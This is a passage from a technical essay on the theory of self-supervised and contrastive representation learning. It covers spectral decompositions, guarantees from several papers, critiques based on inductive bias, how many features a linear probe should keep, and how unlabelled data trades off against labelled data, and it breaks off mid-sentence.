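Under mild conditions, T has a singular value decomposition, as a matrix does. There are functions ψ1, ψ2, … of the first view and η1, η2, … of the second, each with mean square one and orthogonal to the others in its list, such that Tη_i = σ_i ψ_i. The singular value σ_i is the correlation between ψ_i(X1) and η_i(X2). The largest, σ1, is always 1 and belongs to the constant function, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The second, σ2, is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. If the same random procedure produces both views, ψ_i and η_i coincide,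 and a σ_i near 1 means that ψ_i hardly changes from one view to the other.

Together, these functions describe everything the two views share:

$$\frac{p(x_1, x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, \psi_i(x_1)\, \eta_i(x_2).$$

The left-hand side is how many times more often x1 and x2 turn up as copies of one input than they would by chance. The spectral contrastive loss of HaoChen and colleagues fits this ratio by least squares. For a network f with r features it is

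$$L(f) = -2\,E[f(X_1) \cdot f(X_2)] + E\big[(f(X) \cdot f(X'))^2\big],$$

where X and X′ are copies of two inputs drawn independently. Up to a constant, this equals the average squared gap between the ratio and f(x)·f(x′), as expanding the square shows. Since r features can only produce inner products of rank r, minimising the loss is a low-rank approximation problem, and the solution keeps the r largest singular values. The features are √σ_i ψ_i for i up to r, possibly rotated, which makes no difference to a linear probe.

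Other methods learn the same functions. Luthra and colleagues prove this for a method that maximises agreement between the copies while forcing the features to be uncorrelated with unit variance, provided that σ_r is strictly larger than σ_{r+1}. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2021) shows that in the linear case, when each input's coordinates are split at random into two views, contrastive learning keeps the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of products between the views. Noise private to one coordinate never appears in both views, so it drops out, as it did for masked prediction in the model of Medina Moreira and colleagues.

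### Four photographs

Take two photographs of deserts and two of forests, and let the only alteration be a small random crop. In each photograph, 30% of the crops show something found nowhere else, 50% show bare sand (in a desert) or bare leaves (in a forest), and 20% show plain sky, which looks the same in all four. Now take a random crop from one photograph and ask, from the crop alone, how likely each photograph is to be its source. A crop from Desert 1 points back to Desert 1 with an average probability of 0.3 + 0.5/2 + 0.2/4 = 0.6. The full table measures how often each pair of photographs shares an altered copy:

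| Crop taken from | Desert 1 | Desert 2 | Forest 1 | Forest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Desert 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forest 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Forest 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | Desert 1 | Desert 2 | Forest 1 | Forest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
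| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The sign of the second eigenvector gives the class, although the calculation used no labels. The second eigenvalue, 0.8, is the share of crops that are not sky, and 0.3 is the share of crops unique to one photograph.

The table, which compares photographs, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as T, which compares crops. A crop's score is the average score of the photographs it could have come from, which is 1 for sand, −1 for leaves and 0 for sky. This score equals the probability of a desert minus the probability of a forest, given the crop. With r = 2, a probe on the constant and this score therefore has an approximation error b of zero. The rank-two approximation replaces the table's 0.60 and 0.30 with their average, 0.45, and leaves 0.05 unchanged, so it loses the information about which desert a crop came from.

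The class has the second-largest eigenvalue only because the crops share no other property more reliably. Suppose that Desert 1 and Forest 1 were taken at dusk and the others at noon, and that 50% of crops show sky of the matching colour, 30% show sand or leaves, and 20% are unique. The eigenvalue is then 0.7 for the time of day and 0.5 for the class. A network with two features learns the time of day, and a probe for the class does no better than chance. With a third feature, the probe can recover the class exactly again.

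In the earlier sections, redundancy increased the number of directions the probe had to estimate. Here the designer fixes that number, r, in advance, so redundant features that are more stable across the two views than the label take the label's place. The low-rank condition becomes a requirement that few redundant features be more stable than the label.

### The guarantees

For a single class probability f*, the error of a probe with unlimited labels is whatever lies beyond the first r singular functions:

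$$b = \sum_{i > r} c_i^2, \qquad c_i = E[f^*(X_1)\,\psi_i(X_1)].$$

The main theorems differ in what they assume in order to make this sum small.

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the two views are conditionally independent given the class. T then has at most K non-zero singular values, so r = K features are enough if the classes are distinguishable. They show that the average classification loss over tasks that compare two classes is at most a constant times the contrastive loss. In the example, their assumption would remove the crops unique to one photograph, and the two eigenvalues of 0.3 would fall to zero.

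Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2021), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, assume instead that either view alone predicts the label almost as well as both together. Let g(X2) = E[Y | X2] be the prediction from the second view. If the first view adds nothing to it, then f* = Tg. Applying T shrinks the component of g along each η_i by σ_i, so b is at most σ_{r+1}². This guarantee is strong if the singular values drop quickly, but weak if σ_{r+1} is 0.9. To count the features needed, Tosh and colleagues assume there is a hidden variable given which the two views are independent. The original photograph is always such a variable, but HaoChen and colleagues object that it takes far too many values for the result to be useful.

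HaoChen and colleagues only need σ_{r+1} to be somewhat below 1. Let α be the error rate of the best classifier that sees a single altered copy, and let h(x) be 1 or 0 depending on which of two classes that classifier picks. The core of their proof, written in terms of T, has three steps.

1. Each copy of a photograph gets the wrong h with probability at most α, so two copies of the same photograph disagree with probability at most 2α.
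2. Half the probability of disagreement equals the sum of (1 − σ_i)a_i², where a_i is the component of h along ψ_i. That sum is therefore at most α.
3. Every term beyond the first r has a factor of at least 1 − σ_{r+1}, so the part of h that the features miss is at most α/(1 − σ_{r+1}).

In the first version of the example, one crop in five shows only sky, and a guess at its label is wrong half the time, so α is 0.1. With r = 2 the bound is 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14, and the true value is 0.04.

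HaoChen and colleagues interpret 1 − σ_{r+1} using a graph in which each point is a possible altered copy of an input, and the link between two copies is weighted by the probability of drawing them as a pair from one input. The quantity is large when the graph cannot be cut into more than about r/2 pieces without severing many links. The label "dog" can cover separate clusters of French bulldogs and huskies, as long as r is more than twice the number of clusters. Their introduction describes the number of labels needed as linear in r, but the number in the theorem's stated bound grows like K²r³, because the probe's permitted size also grows with r. The saving over supervised learning comes from the bound not depending on the complexity of the network.

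Lee and colleagues dispense with copies of different inputs altogether. They minimise the average squared distance between ψ(X1) and η(X2), and prevent collapse by requiring uncorrelated features with unit variance. This is close to SimSiam, a method that avoids collapse by blocking part of the gradient during training. They give two bounds on the excess risk, up to logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{K\tilde\epsilon_{CI}^2}{\tilde\lambda^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 K}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2 K}{n}.$$

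ε̃_CI measures the dependence between the two views that the label does not explain, for the worst function of X2. λ̃ is the (K−1)-th largest correlation between functions of X2 and functions of the label, and it is zero if the distribution of X2 in some class is a mixture of its distributions in the other classes. λ is the K-th largest correlation between the two views, and α is the error rate of the best classifier from either view.

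All four results need one assumption that keeps the label within reach of a linear probe and another that keeps the number of features small:

| Result | Keeps the label recoverable | Keeps the features few |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Classes have distinguishable copies | The label explains everything the copies share |
| Tosh and colleagues | One view predicts the label as well as two | A hidden variable with few values, or quickly falling σ_i |
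| HaoChen and colleagues | Copies rarely cross classes (small α) | Few clusters, so σ_{r+1} is well below 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | λ̃ well above 0, or small α | Small ε̃_CI, or λ well below 1 |

### When copies of different images never coincide

If every crop in the example is unique to its photograph, the table becomes the identity matrix and all four eigenvalues are 1. A network that learned to separate deserts from forests would then have the same loss, the lowest possible, as one that learned to pair Desert 1 with Forest 1. HaoChen and colleagues' bound divides by 1 − σ_{r+1}, which is zero here.

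*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If altered copies of different images never coincide, randomly reassigning a good representation's features among the images does not raise the loss, but it leaves the features unrelated to the labels. So when there are far fewer features than images, some minimiser of the loss classifies hardly better than chance. Any guarantee that depends only on the alterations, the loss and the number of features must hold for that minimiser too.

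The bound is also weak when copies of different images rarely coincide. If a classifier can identify the source image of a copy with error τ, then 1 − σ_{r+1} is at most about 2τ when r is small compared with the number of images. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to tell which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class a new altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. With τ = 0.005, the bound α/(1 − σ_{r+1}) is at least 100α, so it is useful only if fewer than one copy in a hundred leaves the class in doubt. Their version of the bound also divides any shortfall in training by the square of a gap that is at most 0.01, which multiplies the shortfall by at least 10,000.

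This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks because HaoChen and colleagues define their graph on all possible images, and they concede that two images in a dataset almost never share an altered copy. The set of all dog photographs may contain chains of near-duplicates that no sample of 5,000 includes, and nobody can check whether those chains exist.

But Saunshi and colleagues also ran experiments designed so that altered copies of different inputs never overlap. In one, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on the first few. The alteration multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1, which preserves their signs, so the original input can be recovered from any copy.

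| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Best possible, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model has the worst loss of the five and nearly the best accuracy. Its limitations help, because it can't compute signs.

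A low pretraining loss did not guarantee accurate classification on real images either. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that every altered copy could be matched to its source. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which lack a convolutional network's built-in preference for local patterns, reached a much lower loss than a ResNet-18 but then classified at close to chance. The ResNet did not rely on the added pixels and classified well. With the standard alterations and no added pixels, the three models performed similarly, but an adversarial training procedure still found features with low loss and poor accuracy. On news articles, a simple word-count model reached about 90% accuracy under every alteration they tried, while a transformer was much less reliable.

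### Bringing the network into the theory

The replies mostly accept the objection. Saunshi and colleagues themselves derive a bound for models that are linear in a fixed list of features. The singular values in this bound involve only functions that the model can represent. In the example where inputs are lists of +1s and −1s and the label is the first entry, the bound guarantees that a linear model will classify well if its loss is close to the lowest that any linear model can reach, even though the alterations never overlap.

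HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extend this to nonlinear networks. They count a group of images as a cluster only if the network can output 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere, and cannot split the group further into well-separated parts. A network that responds only to average colour cannot separate two deserts of the same average colour, so they count as one cluster even if their crops never overlap. The number of features then has to match the number of clusters the network can form, which may be far smaller than the number in the data. They estimate that a ResNet-18 can form only a small number of clusters on CIFAR-10.

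The network must be limited but still able to express the label, so the low-rank and rank conditions are again in tension. The theorem also requires the number of features, r, to equal the number of clusters exactly, because extra features in a limited network may be the wrong ones.

Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues (2023), in *The SSL Interplay*, make the trade-off explicit. They analyse a variant of VICReg that includes the spectral contrastive loss as a special case, for models that are linear in a possibly infinite list of features, and add a penalty λ on the size of the weights. In that special case, training finds the leading eigenfunctions of

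$$T_\lambda = T - \lambda K^{-1},$$

where the operator K encodes which functions are easy for the model. When T and K have the same eigenfunctions, each function's score is its stability across copies minus λ times its complexity. Cabannes and colleagues illustrate this with three functions of stability 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 and complexity 0.4, 0.25 and 0.125. With λ below 1 the most stable function wins. Between 1 and 2 the middle one wins, and above 2 the simplest one does, until at λ = 4 the penalty outweighs all three.

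If copies of different images never coincide, every function that is constant across the copies of each image has stability 1, and the penalty selects the simplest of these functions. The alterations determine which functions are constant. Cropping, for instance, suppresses features that combine distant parts of an image, while a typical network is biased towards features that combine few pixels, and the learned features have to fit both biases.

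So a guarantee is possible without overlap, but it requires the label to be simple for the network, which is hard to verify in advance for a large network trained in the usual way. More unlabelled data does not remove the need for such an assumption. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which the pairs of views were not diverse enough to determine the hidden structure of the data, and contrastive training failed to recover it at any sample size unless the model's structure constrained the solution. The right alterations also depend on the network. According to *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), different architectures need recognisably different alterations to learn the same features.

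### Which labels survive, and how fast a probe learns them

One way around the problem is to measure what a trained network kept. Luthra and colleagues' captured posterior energy, B, does this for a two-class label. For ideal features, B is the sum of the squared components of the label's predictor along the r most stable functions, excluding the constant. In the dusk-and-noon example, with one such function, B is zero for the class and as high as possible with those crops for the time of day.

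They tested this by estimating the most stable functions from pairs of altered copies, without labels, and using those functions to predict B for each of the 40 CelebA attributes. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the median gap between the predicted and directly measured B was below 0.05. The agreement was even closer for encoders trained on CelebA itself, but this was almost inevitable because the estimated functions covered nearly everything the features contained.

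Their theory also explains why a handful of examples can be enough even though the classes look spread out. For r uncorrelated features with unit variance, the spread within the two classes, relative to the squared distance between their centres, is (r − B)/(2B) over all directions but only (1 − B)/(2B) along the line that joins the centres. With r = 10 and B = 0.9, the values are 5.1 and 0.06. The classes overlap heavily in nine directions that a linear classifier can ignore, and are tight in the one it uses. On CelebA images not used to estimate B, the formula for that one direction held over more than two orders of magnitude.

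Oberman studies how quickly labels reduce error for a method that gives every image in a fixed pool a score for each class and penalises differences in score between images that share altered copies. Removing one labelled image changes its own fitted score by at most a constant divided by n, the number of labelled images. This stability gives an error bound of C/n plus a floor. The C/n term falls faster in n than the square-root rate that HaoChen and colleagues prove for their probe.

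The constant C grows with the number of separate pieces in the graph, even when they are all the same size. If no two images share a copy, every image is its own piece. With 50,000 images and 2,000 labels, the bound on the error rate is then of order 25, so Saunshi and colleagues' objection applies here too. The lack of shared copies also complicates Oberman's suggestion to rank candidate alterations before training by how much of the graph's weight links images of different classes. A real dataset may have almost no links to measure, so a practitioner would need a looser notion of similarity.

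The CIFAR-10 result, in which a probe on frozen features reached its 90.1% ceiling with about 4% of the labels, is therefore more an observation that the theory aims to explain than a confirmation of it. Oberman fitted a ridge probe and a probe with the graph penalty to the same features, which came from a ResNet pretrained with a standard contrastive method. The graph penalty gave no noticeable improvement, which Oberman attributes to pretraining having already smoothed the features across altered copies of each image. Oberman trained no supervised network for comparison, so the experiment shows how few labels the probe needs to reach its ceiling, but not how many supervised learning would need to outperform it.

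## Choosing how many features to keep

Two-view methods fix the number of features, r, before training, but a linear probe can still use fewer, and often does better with fewer when labels are scarce. Few people try this. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) points out that the best-known studies of linear probes on pretrained image networks all gave the classifier the full feature vector, and none systematically tested whether a shorter one would do better.

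### The keep-or-drop rule

Suppose five uncorrelated features contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 to the variance of the label, and the label noise has variance σ² = 1. With n labels, keeping a feature increases the estimation error by about σ²/n, while dropping it increases the approximation error b by the feature's contribution to the label variance. So a feature is worth keeping when its contribution exceeds about σ²/n, which here is 1/n. This threshold is 0.067 with 15 labels, so the first three features are worth keeping, and 0.01 with 100 labels, so all five are.

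| Features kept | b | n = 15, rough | n = 15, exact | n = 100, rough | n = 100, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.537 | 0.583 | 0.480 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.303 | 0.365 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.270 | 0.362 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.287 | 0.428 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.050 | 0.053 |

The exact columns use the Gaussian formula from the first section, b + r(σ² + b)/(n − r − 1). Comparing that formula at r − 1 and r features gives a stricter rule: the r-th feature is worth keeping only if its contribution exceeds (σ² + b)/(n − r − 1), where b is what the r features don't capture. At 15 labels the third feature barely passes, since it contributes 0.1 and the threshold is 0.097. Keeping all five features instead of three would raise the error by about half.

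In practice the contributions have to be estimated, and 15 labels are too few to do this well. If the features have unit variance, the true coefficients of the third and fifth are 0.32 and 0.14, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.26. Noise also adds 1/n on average to each squared estimate, so a rule that uses estimated contributions should set its threshold near 2/n. It helps a lot to order the features without using the labels, usually by variance, which can be estimated from unlabelled data.

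### Cutting and shrinking

Principal component regression keeps the r directions of largest variance and runs least squares on those. This lowers the estimation term in the bound of Lee and colleagues from σ²d2/n to σ²KM/n. With d2 = 3,072 pixel values in the hidden patch, KM = 40 combinations of the label and the hidden variable, n = 5,000 labels and σ² = 1, the term falls from 0.61 to 0.008. However, the hidden variable exists only in the proof, so the result gives a reason to truncate but not a value for r.

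Truncation could also keep the wrong directions if the dependence that the label and the hidden variable leave unexplained varied more than the part that carries the label. The bound would still hold in this case, but it would be useless, because the term ε_CI²/β² would be about one or more, and ignoring the input gives an error of roughly one.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes ridge regression and truncation as continuous and discrete versions of the same idea, since ridge keeps a fraction of each slope and truncation keeps all of it or none. *Double Descent* (2024) notes that the two are nearly the same when every variance is either much larger or much smaller than the ridge penalty λ.

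Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011) prove in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* that truncation has at most four times the risk of ridge if it keeps exactly the directions whose variance μ is at least the ridge penalty λ. The argument for fixed inputs is short. In a direction that truncation keeps, ridge keeps at least half of the slope, so noise adds at least a quarter of σ²/n to ridge's risk, compared with σ²/n for truncation. In a direction that truncation drops, truncation loses the direction's whole contribution and ridge loses at least a quarter of it.

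The reverse does not hold. In the previous sections' example, with 200 labels, seven useful directions of variance 1 and 993 useless ones of variance 0.1, no ridge penalty worked well. Least squares on the top seven components has an estimation error of about 7σ²/200, or 0.035σ², if there is enough unlabelled data to find them.

### When the label lies along a weak direction

Both methods assume that directions with little variance matter little, which can fail when their coefficients are large. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020) gives a formula for truncation in which each dropped direction adds its squared coefficient times its variance to the error. Dropping a direction with variance 0.1 and a squared coefficient of 10 therefore adds as much error as dropping one with variance 1 and a coefficient of 1.

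Suppose ten features have variance 10 and are unrelated to the label, while an eleventh has variance 0.1 and contributes 1 to the label's variance. There are 50 labels and σ² = 1.

- Least squares on all eleven has an error of about 0.22.
- Truncating to the top ten has an error above 1, which is worse than predicting the average label every time.
- Ridge with λ = 1 keeps 9% of the slope that matters and 91% of the ten that don't, for an error of about 0.99.
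- Ridge with λ = 0.01 recovers the label, but only by shrinking almost nothing, so it saves nothing over least squares.

With 500 useless features instead of ten, 50 labels would not be enough for any of these.

Enough labels can supply a better ordering of the features. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* tests linear discriminant analysis on frozen features. This method finds directions that separate the class averages relative to the spread within classes. The gain could be large. *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (2023) reports that, in tasks with five types of aircraft and one labelled image of each, about 1% of a pretrained model's features gave accuracy comparable to the full set. Keeping only the useful features lowered the error significantly. However, five labelled images may be too few to identify those features.

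### The spiked covariance model

The value of ordering features by variance also depends on how accurately we can estimate the directions of largest variance from unlabelled data. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) work this out exactly for a simple model in *Optimal Representation Size*.

The m unlabelled inputs are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. Their variance is 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where it is ℓ > 1. This is the spiked covariance model, a standard test case for PCA. Pretraining computes the top r principal components of these inputs. The n labelled inputs are a separate sample, and each label is a linear function of the input, with weights w\*, plus noise of variance σ². The downstream step fits the labels by least squares on the r components, using the smallest weights that fit if r exceeds n. The spike in the labelled data may differ from the one in the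 unlabelled data, though I'll mostly assume they match. The formulas hold in the limit where d, m, n and r grow in fixed proportion, and simulations with d = 500 match them closely.

The leading component can be pure noise. With d = 500 coordinates, 500 unlabelled inputs and no spike at all, the sample variances along the principal components range from about 0 to 4, although every true variance is 1. A spike with ℓ = 2 is lost among these. A spike with ℓ = 5 appears as a sample variance of 6.25 and stands out. In general, the leading component carries information about the spike only if

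$$m > \frac{d}{(\ell - 1)^2}.$$

Above this threshold, which statisticians call the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, the squared overlap between the leading component and the spike is

$$c = \frac{1 - \dfrac{d/m}{(\ell-1)^2}}{1 + \dfrac{d/m}{\ell-1}},$$

and below it c is zero. For ℓ = 5 and d = 500 the threshold is about 31 unlabelled examples, and for ℓ = 2 it is 500.

Suppose w\* points along the spike and has squared length 9, and σ² = 1. Above the threshold, keeping only the leading component gives an approximation error of ‖w\*‖² ℓd/((ℓ − 1)²m). Below it, the probe does no better than predicting the average label, which has an error of 45.

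| Unlabelled examples m | Overlap c | Approximation error with one component |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 14.1 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

### Three sources of error

Njaradi and colleagues split the error into missing signal, leaked signal and variance.

The missing signal is the part of w\* that the fit cannot recover. The paper's description covers only the weights inside the kept directions that n labels cannot determine because r exceeds n. The formula also includes the part of w\* outside the kept directions.

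The leaked signal arises because the spike makes the kept and discarded parts of the input correlated. At m = 500 in the table, with w\* scaled to length 1, the kept component has an overlap of √0.75 ≈ 0.87 with w\*, so 0.87 would be the correct coefficient if the discarded part were independent of it. Least squares instead gives 1.08, because the kept component also predicts some of the signal in the discarded part. The larger coefficient raises the squared error in the weights from 0.25 to 0.30 but lowers the prediction error from 0.50 to 0.31. The leak is therefore a problem for interpreting the weights, but a small benefit for predictions on similar data.

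The variance is the familiar estimation error. With r below n it is

$$\frac{r}{n-r}\,(\sigma^2 + \text{signal that the kept components cannot express}),$$

which is the earlier Gaussian formula without the −1. It grows without bound as r approaches n and falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. With 300 labels, the worst possible choice is to keep about 300 components.

Training error does not help choose r. It equals the same bracket times 1 − r/n, so it falls steadily as r grows and reaches zero at r = n, where the variance is largest.

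### When to compress

Keeping all 500 components requires no pretraining, so the error depends only on the labels. In the same example, the formulas give an excess risk of 11.4 with 100 labels, 1.0 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 3,000. Comparing these with the errors for one component gives three regimes.

1. With few labels and few unlabelled examples, keep everything. The leading component is too poorly estimated to rely on. At 100 labels and 100 unlabelled examples, it has an error of 14.1 on its own, against 11.4 for all 500.
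2. With few labels and many unlabelled examples, compress as far as possible. At 100 labels, the leading component on its own wins once there are more than about 125 unlabelled examples. At 3,000 unlabelled examples its error is under 0.5.
3. With many labels, keep nearly everything. At 3,000 labels, one component would need about 7,000 unlabelled examples to match the full set.

The best r jumps at the first of these boundaries. When n is below d, the error has one dip at small r and another at large r, and the best r switches from one to the other. Njaradi and colleagues approximate the switching point in their Corollary 1 by comparing the error with one component to the error with all of them, as I did above.

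The second boundary is gradual. Corollary 2 gives the condition, for n above d, under which dropping the last component starts to reduce the error. This is equivalent to the keep-or-drop rule, which keeps the last component if its contribution exceeds σ²/(n − d). In the example with 1,000 unlabelled examples, the rule keeps all 500 components once there are about 990 labels. With 3,000 unlabelled examples, it takes about 1,800 labels, because more unlabelled data puts more of the signal into the leading component and leaves less in the last one.

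With unlimited unlabelled data and a task only partly aligned with the spike, the full set is best for

$$n > d\left(1 + \frac{1}{S\,(1-A)}\right),$$

where S is ‖w\*‖²/σ², the signal-to-noise ratio, and A is the share of ‖w\*‖² that lies along the spike. With S = 9 and A = 0.5 this is about 611 labels. If the task is fully aligned, there is no such n and compression always helps. At the other extreme, if A is below about 0.12, S is 9 and there are 100 labels, even a perfectly estimated leading component does worse than the full set. This is the weak-direction problem again.

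These results are for least squares without a penalty, which overstates the benefit of truncation. When Njaradi and colleagues added a ridge penalty, increasing it shrank the region where compression is best, because ridge already removes the spike in error near r = n.

### What an unlabelled example is worth

According to its abstract, the paper gives an exact account of how much unlabelled data replaces one labelled example. The account is a map of marginal ratios, which vary widely, rather than a single number. Over a broad region with moderate to large m, adding one unlabelled example reduces the error more than adding one label.

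The one-component probe shows why. Its error is b + (σ² + b)/(n − 2), and b falls in proportion to 1/m. At 100 labels in the running example:

| Unlabelled examples m | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | one unlabelled example is worth nearly 6 labels |
| 3,000 | about equal |
| 10,000 | one label is worth about 8 unlabelled examples |

An extra unlabelled example helps more than an extra label only while the main problem is finding the direction. Once the direction is accurate, most of the remaining error comes from estimating the one slope from the labels.

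The labelled inputs can also reveal the direction, as in ordinary principal component regression, where one sample supplies both the components and the regression. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, derive the best number of components for this method from d, n and the variances. Njaradi and colleagues compared ordinary principal component regression with their two-sample version at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8. When the task was aligned with the spike, components from the unlabelled data did better wherever m exceeded n, and ordinary principal component regression did better elsewhere. When the task was at 45 degrees to the spike, components from the unlabelled data did better only where m was much larger than n. The comparison leaves out pooling both sets of inputs to find the components, which a practitioner would presumably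 do.

### Autoencoders and language models

Njaradi and colleagues then replaced PCA with autoencoders, networks that squeeze the input through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. They used 200 input coordinates, up to 1,200 unlabelled and 1,200 labelled examples, and 20 widths for the narrow layer, and compared the best width with the theory's prediction. The average gap was 7.2% of the 200 coordinates for linear autoencoders and 15.8% for nonlinear ones. PCA itself, which the theory describes exactly, had a gap of 7.1%, so nearly all of the linear autoencoder's gap is probably noise from averaging only five runs per setting. (These figures average over the widths that are best for training error and for test error. For test error alone, the gaps are 8.9%, 18.7% and 8.1%.)

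The nonlinear autoencoders differed most from PCA when unlabelled data was limited. They could memorise a small training set by pushing their hidden units to extreme values, and they matched PCA only when there were at least about three unlabelled examples per coordinate.

The language model tests used Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. For a 70-million-parameter model with 512 features, Njaradi and colleagues computed principal components from up to 102,400 text sequences and trained probes to classify sentence sentiment, using between 100 and 67,349 labels. With 2,000 labels, the best number of components was lower for checkpoints from later in pretraining. With the largest training sets, accuracy kept rising as components were added. With around 100 labels, the best number was also high, but unstable, which they attribute to weak alignment between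 the task and the leading components.

This pattern resembles the theory's prediction, but the test is loose. They use the training step as a proxy for m, and further training changes the features themselves as well as improving the estimate of their main directions. They also report that choosing the number of components always matches or beats using all 512. That is almost guaranteed, because 512 was one of the options and they picked the best option on the same 872 validation sentences they used to score it.

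The label-noise experiment is more convincing. The threshold for keeping a component, σ²/n, rises with the noise, so noisier labels should favour fewer components. Njaradi and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random ones in nine language tasks and left the validation labels unchanged. With components computed from pretraining text, the best number of components fell by an average of 39.9% for the 70-million-parameter model and 50.9% for a 410-million-parameter one. For sentiment classification on the smaller model, it fell from 327 to 154.

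Two tasks did not follow the pattern on the smaller model. The best number of features was about 14 at both ends of the noise range for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and it rose from 12 to 37 for WNLI, a pronoun-resolution task with only 634 training examples. Njaradi and colleagues attribute the WNLI result to the small sample and note that the task's validation set is known to contain training sentences with the opposite label.

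## Comparing the amounts of unlabelled and labelled data

Most of the guarantees so far do not specify how much unlabelled data pretraining needs. Du and Xiang assume that the pretext model has learned E[X2 | X1] perfectly, and Lee and colleagues put the pretext error in a separate term. When unlabelled data is limited, the features are slightly wrong, and adding labels does not reduce the resulting error. Whether pretraining beats supervised learning then depends on how many unlabelled examples there are per label.

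### A general upper bound

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, assume that a hidden variable z, such as a cluster or a set of factors, links the input to the label, so that input and label are independent once z is known. Pretraining picks the model of inputs and z under which the m unlabelled inputs are most probable. The second step keeps that model fixed and uses the n labels to fit a predictor on top of it. They prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

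$$\text{excess risk} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C_{pre}}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_{probe}}{n}}, \qquad \text{against} \quad \sqrt{\frac{C_{full}}{n}} \quad \text{for supervised learning.}$$

Each C measures the complexity of a class of models, roughly by the number of free parameters. C_pre is for the pretraining models, C_probe is for the predictors that can be trained on top of a fixed pretrained model, and C_full is for all combinations of the two. The bound for pretraining is lower if m is much larger than n and C_full is much larger than C_probe. Suppose C_probe is 10, the other two are 1,000, and there are 1,000 labels. The supervised bound is then 1. The pretraining bound is 0.2 with 100,000 unlabelled examples and 1.1 with 1,000, so pretraining doesn't improve the bound here if there are only as many unlabelled examples as labels.

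The bound also requires what Ge and colleagues call the informative condition. Under this condition, a model that gets the distribution of the inputs nearly right must also get the relation between inputs and z nearly right, apart from changes the probe can undo, such as renumbering the clusters. In their counterexample, z = Ax and x is a standard Gaussian vector. The inputs have the same distribution whatever A is, so A can't be learned from the inputs alone, however many there are.

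This comparison is between two upper bounds, so it does not strictly prove that supervised learning does worse. The square roots are also pessimistic, since the error of least squares on d inputs falls like d/n. For Gaussian inputs with d coordinates driven by r hidden factors, Ge and colleagues prove a faster rate of order d/m + r/n, compared with d/n for ordinary regression. But the constants in that rate can be enormous, so it gives little indication of how large m/n has to be.

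### The exact limit

Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, replace the upper bounds with a limit. They let m and n grow together so that m/n tends to a fixed ratio α. Pretraining estimates the parameters of the features by minimising an average loss over the m unlabelled examples, and the probe is ordinary least squares on n separate labelled ones. (They call this second step fine-tuning, though the features stay frozen.) They assume that with unlimited unlabelled data the features would express the best predictor f* exactly, so the rank condition holds by assumption. Then, in the regular case,

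$$n \times \text{excess risk} \;\to\; \sigma^2 d_{eff} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\|L(Z)\|^2.$$

The effective number of parameters, d_eff, is the number of linearly independent features in the ideal representation. Z is the random error in the pretrained parameters, scaled by √m so that its distribution converges to a Gaussian. L is the linear map that takes this error to the part of f* that the features can no longer express.

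The factor 1/α arises as follows.

1. With m unlabelled examples, the pretrained parameters have an error of size about 1/√m.
2. The error tilts the features slightly, so they miss a part of f* proportional to it.
3. The mean square of the missing part is the approximation error b, which is therefore about κ/m, where κ is the average of ‖L(Z)‖².
4. Multiplying by n gives κn/m, or κ/α.

The supervised baseline trains the same model's features and probe together, using only the n labelled examples. Its excess risk is about σ²d_base/n, where d_base is the number of independent ways the predictor can change as all the parameters vary. d_base can be smaller than the parameter count. For example, a predictor θ(w·x) with d coordinates in w has d + 1 parameters, but doubling w and halving θ leaves the predictor unchanged, so d_base is d.

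Pretraining therefore has the lower average error when

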